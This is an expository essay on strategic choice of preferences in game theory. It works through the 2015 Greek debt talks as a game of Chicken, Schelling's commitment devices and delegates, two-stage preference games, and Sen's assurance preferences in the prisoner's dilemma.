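# Choosing which utility function to present: adopted preferences as strategic moves in games of complete information

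## Why a player may gain by wanting something other than its payoff

Game theory is the study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others do. Most game theorists take each party's preferences as given and work out how the parties will act. Some economists and philosophers also ask which preferences a party would choose to act on if it could choose them and the others knew its choice. These often differ from the preferences it started with. A firm that wants to beat its rival can earn more than one that cares only about profit. A negotiator who would rather see the talks fail than give way may get better terms than one who simply wants the best terms on offer.

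Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, a lecture on applied game theory, notes that an isolated decision-maker is always better off with more options, ignoring the time and effort of deciding. By similar reasoning, someone deciding alone cannot gain by pursuing the wrong goal. A diner who orders by somebody else's taste will at best enjoy the meal as much as if they had followed their own. In a game, however, the other players respond to how they expect a player to behave. If they know that it wants something different, they may change their own behaviour in a way that benefits the player more than pursuing the wrong goal hurts it.

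### Best replies, equilibrium and moving first

*Micro-microfoundations* (Lecouteux, 2017) describes the 2015 talks over Greek debt as a game between Athens and Brussels. Athens can accept or refuse austerity measures, and Brussels can give or withhold financial aid. Each pair of actions gives each player a payoff, a number that is higher the better the outcome is for that player. Athens's payoff comes first in each cell.

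| | Brussels gives aid | Brussels gives no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Athens accepts austerity | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Athens refuses austerity | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers rest on the simplifying assumption that either austerity or aid alone would end the crisis. Each side wants the crisis solved but would prefer the other to make the effort. Default, at the bottom right, is the worst outcome for both. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

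A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Brussels gives aid, Athens does best to refuse austerity (a payoff of 3 rather than 2). If Brussels gives nothing, Athens does best to accept austerity (1 rather than 0). An action is dominant if it is the best reply to everything the other player might do, and neither side has a dominant action here.

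A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two equilibria in which both players choose a definite action. In one, Athens refuses and Brussels pays; in the other, Athens accepts and Brussels keeps its money. In a third equilibrium, each side in effect tosses a fair coin. Each then gets 1.5 on average, and Greece defaults one time in four. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, even under complete information, which means that each side knows both sides' possible actions and payoffs, knows that both are rational, and knows that the other knows all this.

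The order of moves could settle the outcome. Suppose Athens could commit to an action first, with Brussels watching. If Athens accepts austerity, Brussels withholds aid and Athens gets 1. If Athens refuses, Brussels gets 1 by giving aid and 0 by withholding it, so it gives aid and Athens gets 3. Athens therefore refuses. This is the Stackelberg outcome, the result when one player commits to an action first and the other replies as best it can. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who introduced timing into the analysis of competing firms in 1934. Athens would like to move first, but nothing in the talks allows it to.

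### Payoff and utility

Textbook game theory assigns each player a single utility function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the consequence of play may be money, winning, or feeling guilt, but only the players' evaluations of it enter the analysis. If a player would feel guilty about winning, its payoffs already include that guilt. On this reading, no player can want anything other than its payoff, because the payoff is defined by what the player wants.

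Studying chosen preferences requires splitting this function in two. A player's concrete payoff, which economists also call its material payoff, is what it finally gains or loses from an outcome. The player uses this payoff to judge which preferences to adopt. The payoff need not be monetary or selfish; for a charity, it might be the number of people fed. The utility function is what the player maximises when it acts. Lecouteux makes the same distinction between the function that determines an individual's gain and the function that determines her choice.

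A player gains from adopting new preferences only if its concrete payoff rises. If satisfying the new preferences counted as a gain in itself, a player would do best to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible value, and Athens could count default as a success.

An adopted utility function is the one that a player, or somebody playing on its behalf, acts on. Lecouteux's opening example is a firm that sets its output to maximise its own profit minus some fraction of its rival's. An announced utility function is one that a player reports to others, whether or not it acts on it. For example, a woman dividing an estate with her brother may tell the arbitrator that the piano means everything to her when she intends to sell it. A counterfactual utility function is one that a player did not start with but acts as if it held. Lecouteux, with Kant in mind, gives the example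 of a philanthropist who helps the needy because duty requires it and not merely from sympathy. She acts as if their relief were her own gain, so her counterfactual utility function is also an adopted one. She may eventually come to enjoy giving, and that enjoyment would then be part of her concrete payoff, but Lecouteux sets this possibility aside and treats adopted preferences purely as instruments.

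### Athens holds out whatever happens

The Greek government had won its election on a promise to accept no further austerity. Suppose that keeping this promise comes to matter more to Athens than paying the debt, so that it prefers to refuse whatever Brussels does. Brussels keeps its old preferences. Lecouteux represents the game they now play like this:

| | Brussels gives aid | Brussels gives no aid |
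|---|---|---|
| Athens accepts austerity | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Athens refuses austerity | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

Refusal is now dominant for Athens, with a payoff of 3 rather than 0 if aid comes and 1 rather than 0 if it does not. Brussels can therefore count on refusal, and it gives the aid because it gets 1 by doing so and 0 otherwise. This is the only remaining equilibrium. In the concrete payoffs of the first table, Athens gets 3, where it might have ended with 1. Athens has reached the Stackelberg outcome without moving first.

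Most of the changes to Athens's numbers make no difference. Athens only had to reverse its ranking for the case in which Brussels gives nothing, where refusal brings a concrete payoff of 0 and acceptance brings 1. It gains because Brussels, knowing that Athens would now refuse even at a loss to itself, gives aid. Refusal is the best reply to aid under both the old function and the new, so Athens does not end up acting against its concrete interest. It would lose by its new preferences only if Brussels still gave nothing, perhaps because Brussels had changed its own preferences in the same way, and then each would get 0.

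In Lecouteux's example, an aggressive firm and its rival choose their outputs at the same time, which economists call a Cournot game. If the rival knows that the aggressive firm cares about outdoing it, it expects a large output and cuts its own. With the right weight on the rival's profit, the aggressive firm reaches the Stackelberg outcome as leader. Given the rival's output, it could earn more by producing a little less, but if the rival expected it to do so, the advantage would be gone. In Chicken, the adopted preference selects one of the equilibria of the original game, whereas here it produces an outcome that was not an equilibrium, and the firm has to forgo some profit to sustain it.

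### Bluff and commitment

If Athens says that it prefers default to austerity but would still follow its concrete payoffs when the time came, Lecouteux calls the statement a bluff. Under complete information, Brussels knows which function Athens acts on, so it can ignore the announcement and withhold the aid. Athens then accepts, because accepting gives it 1 and refusing gives it 0, and Brussels gets 3. Athens could use the same words to announce a commitment, which in Lecouteux's sense is a preference that Athens would act on after a refusal of aid.

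A committed player must therefore give up its old objective. Lecouteux accepts this for the aggressive firm, arguing that its true objective is now to beat the competition and that the higher profit is a fortunate by-product. If the firm still meant to maximise profit in the end, its rival would anticipate that and treat the aggression as a bluff.

Yanis Varoufakis, a game theorist who was the Greek finance minister in early 2015, insisted in the New York Times that he was not bluffing, and appealed to Kant and to doing what is right because it is right. Business Insider's *Greece's finance minister says the country won't back down in crucial negotiations* reported him as saying that Greece would not cross its own red lines because otherwise they would be "merely a bluff". A commentator on openDemocracy took his denial that he was bluffing for a classic bargaining move, meant to convince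 readers that the lines were real. Lecouteux thinks Varoufakis was probably sincere, and points out that Greece adopted an austerity plan only after his position had become a minority one in the government and he had resigned.

That is fair evidence about the minister but much weaker evidence about the Greek government. His convictions bind the government only while he can decide for it, and the later plan suggests that the government as a whole still ranked austerity above default. The payoffs are also a guess. Writing during the talks, Gligorov (2015) observed in *Greek negotiations* that outsiders did not know the payoffs and had to infer them from the players' conduct. Lecouteux suggests that the government could have committed itself through its electoral promise, because voters may punish a government at the next election for breaking one. That prospect did not prevent the later plan.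 His results hold only if players have a way to keep their commitments, such as promises of this kind or contracts, or if evolution has shaped their preferences for them.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the underlying idea in the 1950s. Myerson recalls in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

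Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so a lie about it would be useless. Schelling's advice is to make the claim true. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. At any higher price the house would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and he can prove it. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. (Or the seller can look for the third party and pay him to call off the bet, a weakness that Schelling points out himself.)

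The bet changes the buyer's concrete payoffs, because he really would lose the $5,000. A buyer who sincerely could not bear to pay more than $16,000 would be in the same bargaining position with no money at stake. Armies also change the situation their soldiers face. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, Cortés burned his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat, whereas most armies leave retreat physically possible but deter it by shooting deserters. Soldiers who would rather die than run would stay and fight without either measure.

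In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described a general form of commitment in which a player visibly and irreversibly reduces some of its own payoffs. In one of his examples, Column moves first and Row replies. Without a commitment, Column gets 5 and Row gets 2. Suppose Row first attaches a penalty of 5 to the reply it would have made. Column sees that Row will now choose the other reply whatever Column does, so Column changes its own move. Row ends with 5 and never incurs the penalty. Lecouteux's second table has much the same structure and cuts Athens's numbers for accepting austerity from 2 and 1 to 0.

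Schelling saw that a person's values could serve the same purpose as a penalty. He had heard secondhand that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate values that make them hard to threaten, such as indifference to their own injuries. It may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational", he wrote. A generation later, Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, built a model in which tastes emerge because they bind people to conduct that will later look unattractive. His example is a person who blushes when lying. The blush is embarrassing at the time, but a reputation for blushing can be an advantage in ventures that require trust.

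Someone who cannot change her own wants may be able to delegate the decision to a person whose wants are more useful. Schelling's 1956 essay gives the example of a motorist settling a claim out of court. The insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. The book's harsher examples include the use of "thugs and sadists" to collect extortion money, because they will carry out a threat that their employer might shrink from. Schelling also gives a numerical example. Column again moves first, choosing I or II, and the reply is i or ii. Each cell gives the payoffs of Row, a possible delegate and Column, in that order.

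| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Reply i | 5, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Reply ii | 0, 1, 4 | 1, 0, 5 |

If Row replies in person, it will answer I with i and II with ii. Column then gets 3 from I and 5 from II, so it plays II and Row gets 1. A delegate would choose i in either case, since it gets 2 rather than 1 after I, and 1 rather than 0 after II. Against the delegate, Column gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so it plays I and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the delegate's 2, it keeps 3.

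The delegate needs only different payoffs that Column knows about, not special skill or toughness. But Row must give up the decision irrevocably. If Column played II anyway, Row would want the decision back, because the delegate's reply would give Row 0 and Row's own reply would give it 1. So if Column believes that Row can take the decision back, Column will play II.

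## How choosing a utility function turns one game into two stages

In Schelling's delegate example, Row hands the decision to somebody with different payoffs, and then Column and the delegate play. Column cannot appoint a delegate. If it could, Row's best appointment would depend on Column's, and the choice of delegates would itself be a game. The same is true whenever more than one player can choose the preferences it will act on.

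*Strategic moves and commitment*, a set of course notes on behavioural economics, describes every commitment as turning a single-stage game into a two-stage one, with the commitment in the first stage and the original game in the second. If the commitment is a choice of utility function, the players have the same actions in the second stage as in the original game, but they may value the outcomes differently.

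### The two stages

The construction starts from a base game, which consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the concrete payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. Each player is then given a set of utility functions it could adopt. This set normally includes the player's own concrete payoff, so a player can leave its preferences as they are.

In the preference stage, all players simultaneously choose a utility function from their sets, then see each other's choices. They next play the induced game, which has the same actions as the base game, but each player maximises the function it has adopted. The Nash equilibria of the induced game therefore depend on the adopted functions.

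The concrete payoffs come back in at the end, as the measure of how well each player chose its preferences. Suppose the players adopt the functions *u* = (*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) and then play the equilibrium *x*(*u*) of the induced game. The value of this to player *i* is

*V*ᵢ(*u*) = πᵢ(*x*(*u*)),

where πᵢ is its concrete payoff. Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, rank preferences in this way. They hold everyone else's preferences fixed, vary one person's, and compare the resulting equilibria by what that person originally wanted.

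The set of available functions can be wide or narrow. Lecouteux lets each player adopt any weighted sum of all the players' concrete payoffs. His aggressive firm adopts one such sum, and Athens could adopt another to make refusal dominant in the Greek debt game. If Athens subtracts half of Brussels's payoff from its own, it values accepting austerity at 1 with aid and at −0.5 without. It values refusing at 2.5 with aid and at 0 without, so it refuses in both cases. Subtracting any fraction above a third has the same effect.

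The construction applies even when nobody chooses preferences deliberately. Economists had earlier used it to model natural selection, which favours preferences that bring higher concrete payoffs over many generations. Wolpert and colleagues apply it to people who learn over a lifetime which moods or "personas" serve them best. They also point out that the evolutionary models rely on the unstated assumption that players signal their preferences honestly. Otherwise every signal could be a bluff, and play would revert to the equilibrium of the original payoffs.

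### Solving the second stage first

Game theorists usually assume that a player keeps one utility function throughout a game, but here it may change halfway through. In *Solving the Prisoners' Dilemma*, an undated blog post, Panchekha observes that one therefore cannot simply write the whole game as a table and look for its equilibria. One can still work backwards by finding what the players would do in each induced game, and then which functions they would adopt if they foresaw this.

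Another way to avoid the difficulty is to treat the player who chooses the preferences and the player who acts on them as two players. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2022), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, describe a first stage in which each player chooses preferences for her "second-stage self". Each of these selves has a single, fixed utility function, so the standard theory applies. Schelling's delegate has the same role as a second-stage self, but is a different person from the first-stage player.

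The standard solution for games with several stages is subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning every later part that could be played as a game on its own. The two-stage game has one subgame for each combination of utility functions the players might adopt.

This requirement rules out empty threats. Suppose Brussels keeps its original payoffs but plans to withhold aid if Athens adopts preferences that make refusal dominant. If Athens believed this, it would expect to get 0 from adopting those preferences, so it would not adopt them. Brussels would never have to carry out the plan, so the plan could be part of a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. But if Athens did adopt those preferences, Brussels would get 1 by giving aid and 0 by withholding it. Withholding is therefore not part of any equilibrium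 of that induced game, and subgame perfection excludes the plan.

Lecouteux's own solution, the subgame perfect equilibrium of commitment, consists of a choice of weights for every player and a combination of actions. The actions must be a Nash equilibrium of the game that those weights induce. The weights must be a Nash equilibrium of the preference stage, meaning that no player could get a strictly higher concrete payoff by changing only its own weights. A player considering such a change must compare the old equilibrium with the equilibrium of the new induced game, in which the other players may act differently even though their preferences are the same.

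A full strategy in the two-stage game would also specify what a player does after every combination of preferences the players might adopt. Lecouteux can leave this out because he assumes that each induced game has exactly one equilibrium.

### When both governments can hold out

So far only Athens has changed its preferences in the Greek debt game. Now suppose Brussels can also harden its preferences. Each government either keeps its concrete payoffs or adopts a utility function under which holding out is its dominant strategy. For Athens, holding out means refusing austerity, and for Brussels it means withholding aid.

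Three of the four combinations are easy to solve. If only Athens hardens, Brussels gives aid and the payoffs are 3 for Athens and 1 for Brussels. If only Brussels hardens, Athens accepts austerity and the payoffs are 1 and 3. If both harden, Greece defaults and each gets 0. If neither hardens, they play the original game of Chicken. Suppose for now that they reach its mixed equilibrium, the coin toss that gives each 1.5 on average. The preference stage then looks like this, with Athens's concrete payoff first:

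| | Brussels keeps its payoffs | Brussels hardens |
|---|---|---|
| Athens keeps its payoffs | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 3 |
| Athens hardens | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. If the other side keeps its payoffs, hardening is better (3 rather than 1.5), and if the other side hardens, keeping is better (1 rather than 0). There are two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one government hardens and the other gives way. The dispute over who should make the effort has become a dispute over who may commit itself, and the payoffs again don't determine who wins it.

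There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let *q* be the probability that the other government hardens. A government that keeps its payoffs expects 1.5(1 − *q*) + *q*, and one that hardens expects 3(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 0.6, and each government then gets 1.2 on average. Greece defaults 40 per cent of the time, because both governments harden in 36 per cent of cases and, in another 4 per cent, neither hardens but both randomly choose to hold out. Without the preference stage, the mixed equilibrium gave each side 1.5 and led to default a quarter of the time. The ability to choose preferences can therefore leave both governments worse off when both have it, even though it benefits Athens when only Athens has it.

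### Every pure equilibrium survives

Every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game (one in which no player randomizes) can still occur when players choose their preferences, provided that they may adopt any utility function. If each player adopts a function that makes its own action in that equilibrium strictly dominant, the original outcome is the only equilibrium of the induced game.

No player can gain by changing its adopted preferences alone. The others would still play their equilibrium actions, because these are dominant for them, and the player's original action was already its best reply to those actions, as measured by its concrete payoff. Lecouteux (2013), in *Choosing one's preferences*, similarly reports that there is always at least one equilibrium choice of preferences that leads to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

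An invented example shows how bad the surviving outcome can be. A customer decides whether to buy from a baker, who chooses to bake with butter or margarine. The customer cannot tell the difference before paying. The baker's payoff comes first.

| | Customer buys | Customer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Baker uses butter | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Baker uses margarine | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Using margarine is the baker's dominant strategy. The customer knows this and stays away, so each gets 1, although both would prefer a sale of buttered bread. Suppose the baker adopts a preference for using margarine and the customer a preference for staying at home, whatever the other does. If only the baker switched to preferring butter, the customer would still stay away and the baker would get 0. If only the customer switched to preferring to buy, he would get margarine and a payoff of 0. Neither has any reason to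 adopt different preferences, so they stay in the bad equilibrium.

The argument doesn't extend as neatly to mixed equilibria. A player with a strictly dominant action never randomises, so no player can adopt preferences that force it to toss a fair coin. It can adopt a utility function that makes it indifferent between its actions, but tossing a coin is then only one of many optimal choices, and the outcome depends on what the other players expect it to do.

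### Why keeping one's own payoffs is often not an equilibrium

The bad outcome in the bakery persists only because the customer's preferences have changed too. If he kept his original payoffs, he would buy if he expected butter and stay away if he expected margarine. The baker could then gain by adopting a strong aversion to selling margarine. Butter would become her dominant strategy, and the customer would buy. This is her Stackelberg outcome, and it would raise her concrete payoff from 1 to 2.

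In a two-player game, suppose player 1 adopts a utility function that makes dominant the action it would choose as a Stackelberg leader. If player 2 has kept its own payoffs, it plays its best reply to that action, and player 1 gets its Stackelberg payoff, provided that player 2 breaks any ties in player 1's favor. Whenever this payoff is higher than what player 1 would get if both players kept their preferences, both keeping them is not an equilibrium of the preference stage.

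Lecouteux states his 2013 condition in terms of outcomes, writing that players commit themselves to new preferences "as soon as there exists a Stackelberg equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium". The bakery meets this condition because butter and a sale are not a Nash equilibrium, since a baker who was sure of a sale would rather use margarine. Chicken doesn't meet it, because Athens's Stackelberg outcome, in which it refuses and Brussels pays, is also a Nash equilibrium, and so is the outcome that Brussels would choose as leader.

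Yet keeping one's payoffs is not an equilibrium in Chicken either. No outcome gives both governments 3, so if both keep their payoffs, at least one gets less than 3 and would gain by hardening. The 2013 condition is therefore sufficient, leaving aside ties, but not necessary. Keeping preferences fails to be an equilibrium whenever some player's Stackelberg payoff exceeds what it would get if everyone kept their preferences.

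Lecouteux's 2017 paper covers games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as quantities of output. Suppose player *i* changes the weights in its utility function and the others keep theirs. The others would still respond to any given action of *i* as before, so the new weights affect *i*'s concrete payoff only by changing *i*'s own action, to which the others then respond.

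Let Ψᵢ(*x*ᵢ) be the concrete payoff that *i* gets from the action *x*ᵢ once the others have given their best replies. A Stackelberg leader would maximise this function. If σᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* puts on player *j*'s payoff, a small change in the weight changes *i*'s own payoff at the rate

Ψᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) × ∂*x*ᵢ/∂σᵢⱼ.

All players are content with their original preferences only if this product is zero for each of them. The first factor, the slope of Ψᵢ, is zero when *i* would gain nothing by moving first. With two players, this happens if the other player's action makes no difference to *i* at the margin, or if the other player would not respond to a small change in *i*'s action. The second factor is zero when a new weight would not change *i*'s action. Lecouteux interprets this as perfectly aligned or perfectly opposed interests, where the action that is best for *i* is already best, or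 worst, for everyone else. In all other cases, at least one player does better by giving some weight, positive or negative, to another player's payoff. These conditions on slopes rule out gains only from small changes of preference, so a player might still gain from a large one.

In matching pennies, a player who keeps the original payoffs is safe whatever preferences the opponent adopts. Each of two players shows heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. A player who adopted a strong enough preference for heads would always show heads, and would lose every time to an opponent who knew this and kept the original payoffs. Such an opponent can always toss a fair coin and break even on average, so in equilibrium it averages at least zero. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, no adopted preference can earn a player more than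 zero on average against such an opponent.

Sometimes a leader does best by committing to a random choice, which game theorists call a Stackelberg mixed strategy. If the baker could commit to using butter slightly more than half the time, the customer would still buy, and the baker's payoff would be nearly 2.5 instead of 2. Conitzer notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that one can treat such a strategy as a subgame perfect equilibrium of a corresponding game with successive moves, but argues that it also deserves study on its own.

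To get this result, the baker would need preferences that make her indifferent between butter and margarine, since she cannot get it by making one ingredient dominant. The customer would also have to expect her to mix the two in the right proportion. If he expected mostly margarine, he would stay away, and that would also be an equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium to expect

The indifferent baker is an example of a more general problem. If an induced game has several equilibria, the value of the adopted preferences depends on which equilibrium the players expect. We must therefore specify which equilibrium *x*(*u*) denotes before the formula *V*ᵢ(*u*) = πᵢ(*x*(*u*)) has a definite value.

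In the Greek game, the difficulty arises when both governments keep their payoffs. I assumed above that they would then toss coins. The table compares this with other expectations and shows, for each, whether both governments could keep their payoffs in an equilibrium of the preference stage.

| If both keep their payoffs, | Value to Athens | Value to Brussels | Can both keep them? |
|---|---|---|---|
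| each expects its own best equilibrium | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| each expects its own worst equilibrium | 1 | 1 | No |
| both expect the mixed equilibrium | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| both expect Brussels to pay | 3 | 1 | No |

Optimism produces the odd result in the first row. Athens and Brussels each expect to get 3 without hardening their preferences, so neither sees a reason to change. But no outcome gives both of them 3, so at least one is mistaken. If each holds out because it believes the other will give way, Greece defaults.

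Pessimism avoids this danger because a pessimistic government expects only the lowest payoff it could get in equilibrium. The two sides' forecasts may still be inconsistent. If Athens and Brussels each expect 1 from the unchanged game, they are expecting different equilibria, and if either is right, the other will get more than it expects. Pessimism also makes hardening look more attractive, because the government compares a sure 3 from hardening with the 1 it fears from the unchanged game.

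*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (July 2026) gives an example of how much a leader can lose by being optimistic. The leader picks one of two actions, and two followers then play a game with each other. The leader loses whatever the followers gain in total. After the first action, the followers have two pure equilibria, in which the leader loses 4 or 6. After the second, they also have two, in which the leader loses 2 or 200. An optimistic leader chooses the second action in the hope of losing only 2, but both followers prefer the equilibrium in which the leader loses 200 and have every reason to play it. A pessimistic leader chooses the first action and never loses more than 6. This leader chooses an action, but a player choosing a utility function faces the same problem whenever the induced game has several equilibria.

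A fixed selection rule, known to all players, assigns one equilibrium to every induced game, so the preference stage becomes an ordinary game with a definite payoff in each cell. The rule might reflect a convention, past experience or the symmetry of the situation. If two governments both keep their original preferences, the mixed equilibrium is the only one that treats them alike.

A rule that favours a player in the base game may not favour that player overall. Suppose everyone expects Brussels to pay if neither government hardens, as in the last row of the table. Athens then gets 3 against an unchanged Brussels whether or not it hardens, but does worse by hardening if Brussels hardens too. If Athens keeps its payoffs for this reason, Brussels gains by hardening, and Athens gets 1. In another equilibrium Athens hardens and gets 3, but to do so it must take a risk that seems to bring it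 no benefit.

Lecouteux avoids the selection problem by assuming that every induced game has a unique equilibrium. He calls this a very strong assumption but argues that his main results would hold without it. He seems right about the finding that players often gain by changing their preferences, because a dominant action leaves little doubt about what will follow. The assumption matters more for the value of keeping one's original payoffs, as Chicken shows.

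Subgame perfection doesn't solve the problem either. It requires the players to reach an equilibrium of each induced game but doesn't specify which one. A player may therefore keep its preferences only because the analyst assumes that any change would lead to an equilibrium it dislikes. Halpern and colleagues consider this too permissive and compare it with stricter concepts, under which a change is unprofitable only if no resulting equilibrium, or no plausible one, makes the player better off.

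### Agents that always adopt the most useful preferences

In *Moral Prisoners*, a sequel to his earlier post, Panchekha extends the choice of preferences from a single game to every game an agent plays. The agent has an original utility function *u*. In each game, it chooses a function *u*′ that will make the outcome as good as possible according to *u*, and the other players know that it will act on *u*′. Panchekha calls such an agent "moral" because he hopes that such agents would cooperate where ordinary rational agents would not.

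The definition does not require kindness, and Athens meets it by hardening its preferences while Brussels keeps its own. Chicken is therefore a counterexample to Panchekha's suspicion, in the earlier post, that a player could not help itself by adopting values that hurt others. He reasons that the other player can always keep its original values, and that a player facing those values can do no better than keep its own. But against a Brussels with its original values, Athens gets 3 by hardening instead of the 1.5 it would get from tossing coins, while Brussels falls from 1.5 to 1.

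Panchekha recognises that utility functions are difficult to compare when they lead to several equilibria. He suggests preferring one function to another if its worst equilibrium is at least as good as the other's best, judged by the player's original function. This rule works in Chicken. If Brussels keeps its payoffs, Athens gets 3 for certain by hardening, and 3, 1.5 or 1 by keeping its own payoffs. But the rule cannot rank a function that leads to either 0 or 5 against one that leads to 2 for certain. An optimist would choose the first and a pessimist the second. Panchekha thinks the rule is too restrictive outside simple cases.

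He also asks whether a world of such agents would avoid the spirals of distrust that trap rational agents. It would not if the two governments can only keep their payoffs or harden. The best choice for each depends on what the other adopts, so neither can work out what to do just from the instruction to adopt the most useful preferences. In the mixed equilibrium they do worse than two ordinary governments that toss coins. A wider choice of preferences may allow better equilibria, but agents who fit the definition won't necessarily reach them.

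Panchekha argues that an agent that can choose the utility function it acts on gains nothing by also choosing the function it uses to make that choice. Any function it might end up acting on was already available at the start, so it can pick the best one directly by its original standard. Judging by another standard might lead it to pick a worse one, but never a better one.

The argument is sound if nobody else responds to the standard the agent judges by. But similar reasoning would show that adopting any new preference is pointless, since a player could already take the same actions under its old preferences. Adopted preferences benefit a player because other players see them and respond. An agent could gain in the same way if other players could also see, before the preference stage, how it will choose its preferences.

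Suppose Athens comes to judge preferences by a standard under which hardening is always right, and Brussels learns this before choosing its own preferences. Brussels can then expect Athens to harden whatever Brussels does, so it keeps its payoffs and gives aid. By its original standard, Athens gains from the change, getting 3 instead of the 1.2 it would have got in the mixed equilibrium of the preference stage.

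But Brussels could do the same, and the two governments would then play Chicken a third time. If each gets *v* when neither commits itself at a given stage, the mixed equilibrium of that stage gives each an average payoff of 3/(4 − *v*). In the base game *v* is 2, the payoff when both give way, so each gets 1.5. Adding one preference stage lowers this to 1.2, and adding another before it lowers it to about 1.07. As the number of stages grows, the average payoff approaches 1, which is what a government gets by giving way to a determined opponent, and the chance of default approaches one half. So each government may want to commit itself at an earlier stage than the other, but if both can keep adding stages and they play the mixed equilibrium each time, both become worse off.

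## The prisoner's dilemma when players choose their preferences

Athens gained in Chicken by making itself less willing to yield. That doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players already have a dominant action and would be better off if neither took it. In the usual story, the police separately question two prisoners, Ann and Ben, about a crime they committed together. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. The payoffs are the number of years each will be free out of the next five, with Ann's listed first.

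| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 years by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She therefore defects, he does the same, and each gets 1 year, though each would have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Ann can't escape this by changing only her own preferences. If Ben keeps his, he will defect whatever hers are, and she can get at most 1. The question is therefore whether there are preferences that each player would adopt if they expected the other to adopt them too.

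### Cooperating whatever the other does

The simplest candidate is a utility function that makes cooperation dominant. If Ann adopts one and Ben keeps his original payoffs, she gets 0 and he gets 5. If both adopt one, each gets 3, but either could have gotten 5 by keeping their original payoffs. The preference stage is then another prisoner's dilemma with the same numbers, in which keeping one's original payoffs is equivalent to defecting.

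The economist Amartya Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, considered preferences of this kind, which he called other-regarding. A person with these preferences ranks mutual cooperation first, then cooperating alone, then defecting alone, and mutual defection last, so she always cooperates. The philosopher Duncan Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, objects that a rational prisoner would not adopt this ordering. If the other prisoner hasn't changed his preferences, he will exploit her, and if he has, she would have done better to keep her original preferences and exploit him.

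### Sen's assurance preferences

Sen also proposed an ordering that is harder to exploit. It again ranks mutual cooperation first, but puts defecting alone second, mutual defection third, and cooperating alone last. A player with these assurance preferences wants to cooperate if the other player cooperates and to defect if the other player defects.

Ann could acquire these preferences by coming to dislike betraying a cooperator so much that her utility for defecting alone fell from 5 to 2. Her utilities for the other outcomes would still equal her concrete payoffs, so in Sen's order her utilities would be 3, 2, 1 and 0. Panchekha's *Moral Prisoners* relies on the same distaste for defecting alone.

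The next table gives the payoffs when each prisoner can keep the original preferences, always cooperate, or adopt assurance preferences. Two players with assurance preferences are assumed to cooperate.

| | Ben keeps his payoffs | Ben always cooperates | Ben adopts assurance preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps her payoffs | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ann always cooperates | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
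| Ann adopts assurance preferences | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If Ben has assurance preferences and Ann keeps her payoffs, he knows that she will defect, so he defects too and she gets 1. If she also adopts assurance preferences, she gets 3. The same holds for Ben, so with these three options, mutual adoption of assurance preferences is an equilibrium of the preference stage. Ann also loses nothing by adopting them if Ben keeps his payoffs, because she then gets 1 either way.

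Ann still does worse with assurance preferences when she meets someone who always cooperates. She gets 3, but could have had 5 without them. Macintosh concludes that a rational prisoner would prefer a utility function that made her cooperate with assurance players but defect against unconditional cooperators.

Concern for the other prisoner is not enough to produce assurance preferences. Lecouteux's players adopt weighted sums of everyone's payoffs. If Ann adds a fraction σ of Ben's payoff to her own, she prefers to cooperate with a cooperator only if 3 + 3σ > 5, so σ must exceed 2/3. She prefers to defect against a defector only if 1 + σ > 5σ, so σ must be less than 1/4. No σ meets both conditions, so no weighted sum gives her assurance preferences in this game. An assurance player doesn't care about the other to a fixed degree, since what she wants to do depends on how he behaves.

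### Acting as if one had different preferences

Under Sen's proposal, the prisoners can still care about their sentences. As Macintosh reports it, if both acted as if they had either of the two moral orderings, both would do better, judged by their original preferences. Sen concluded that people should bring each other up to have such preferences, or at least to act as if they had them. He also suggested that a morality could rank preference orderings as well as actions or outcomes. On this view, a person may be moral because she is prepared not to act on her worse preferences, even though she still has them.

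An as-if ordering is a counterfactual utility function. Peacock, writing on Sen's critique of self-interest, finds that Sen used strikingly similar language to describe as-if rankings and violations of what he called self-goal choice. People violate self-goal choice when they act on something other than their own goals. Lecouteux's committed player, by contrast, has made the new goal its own.

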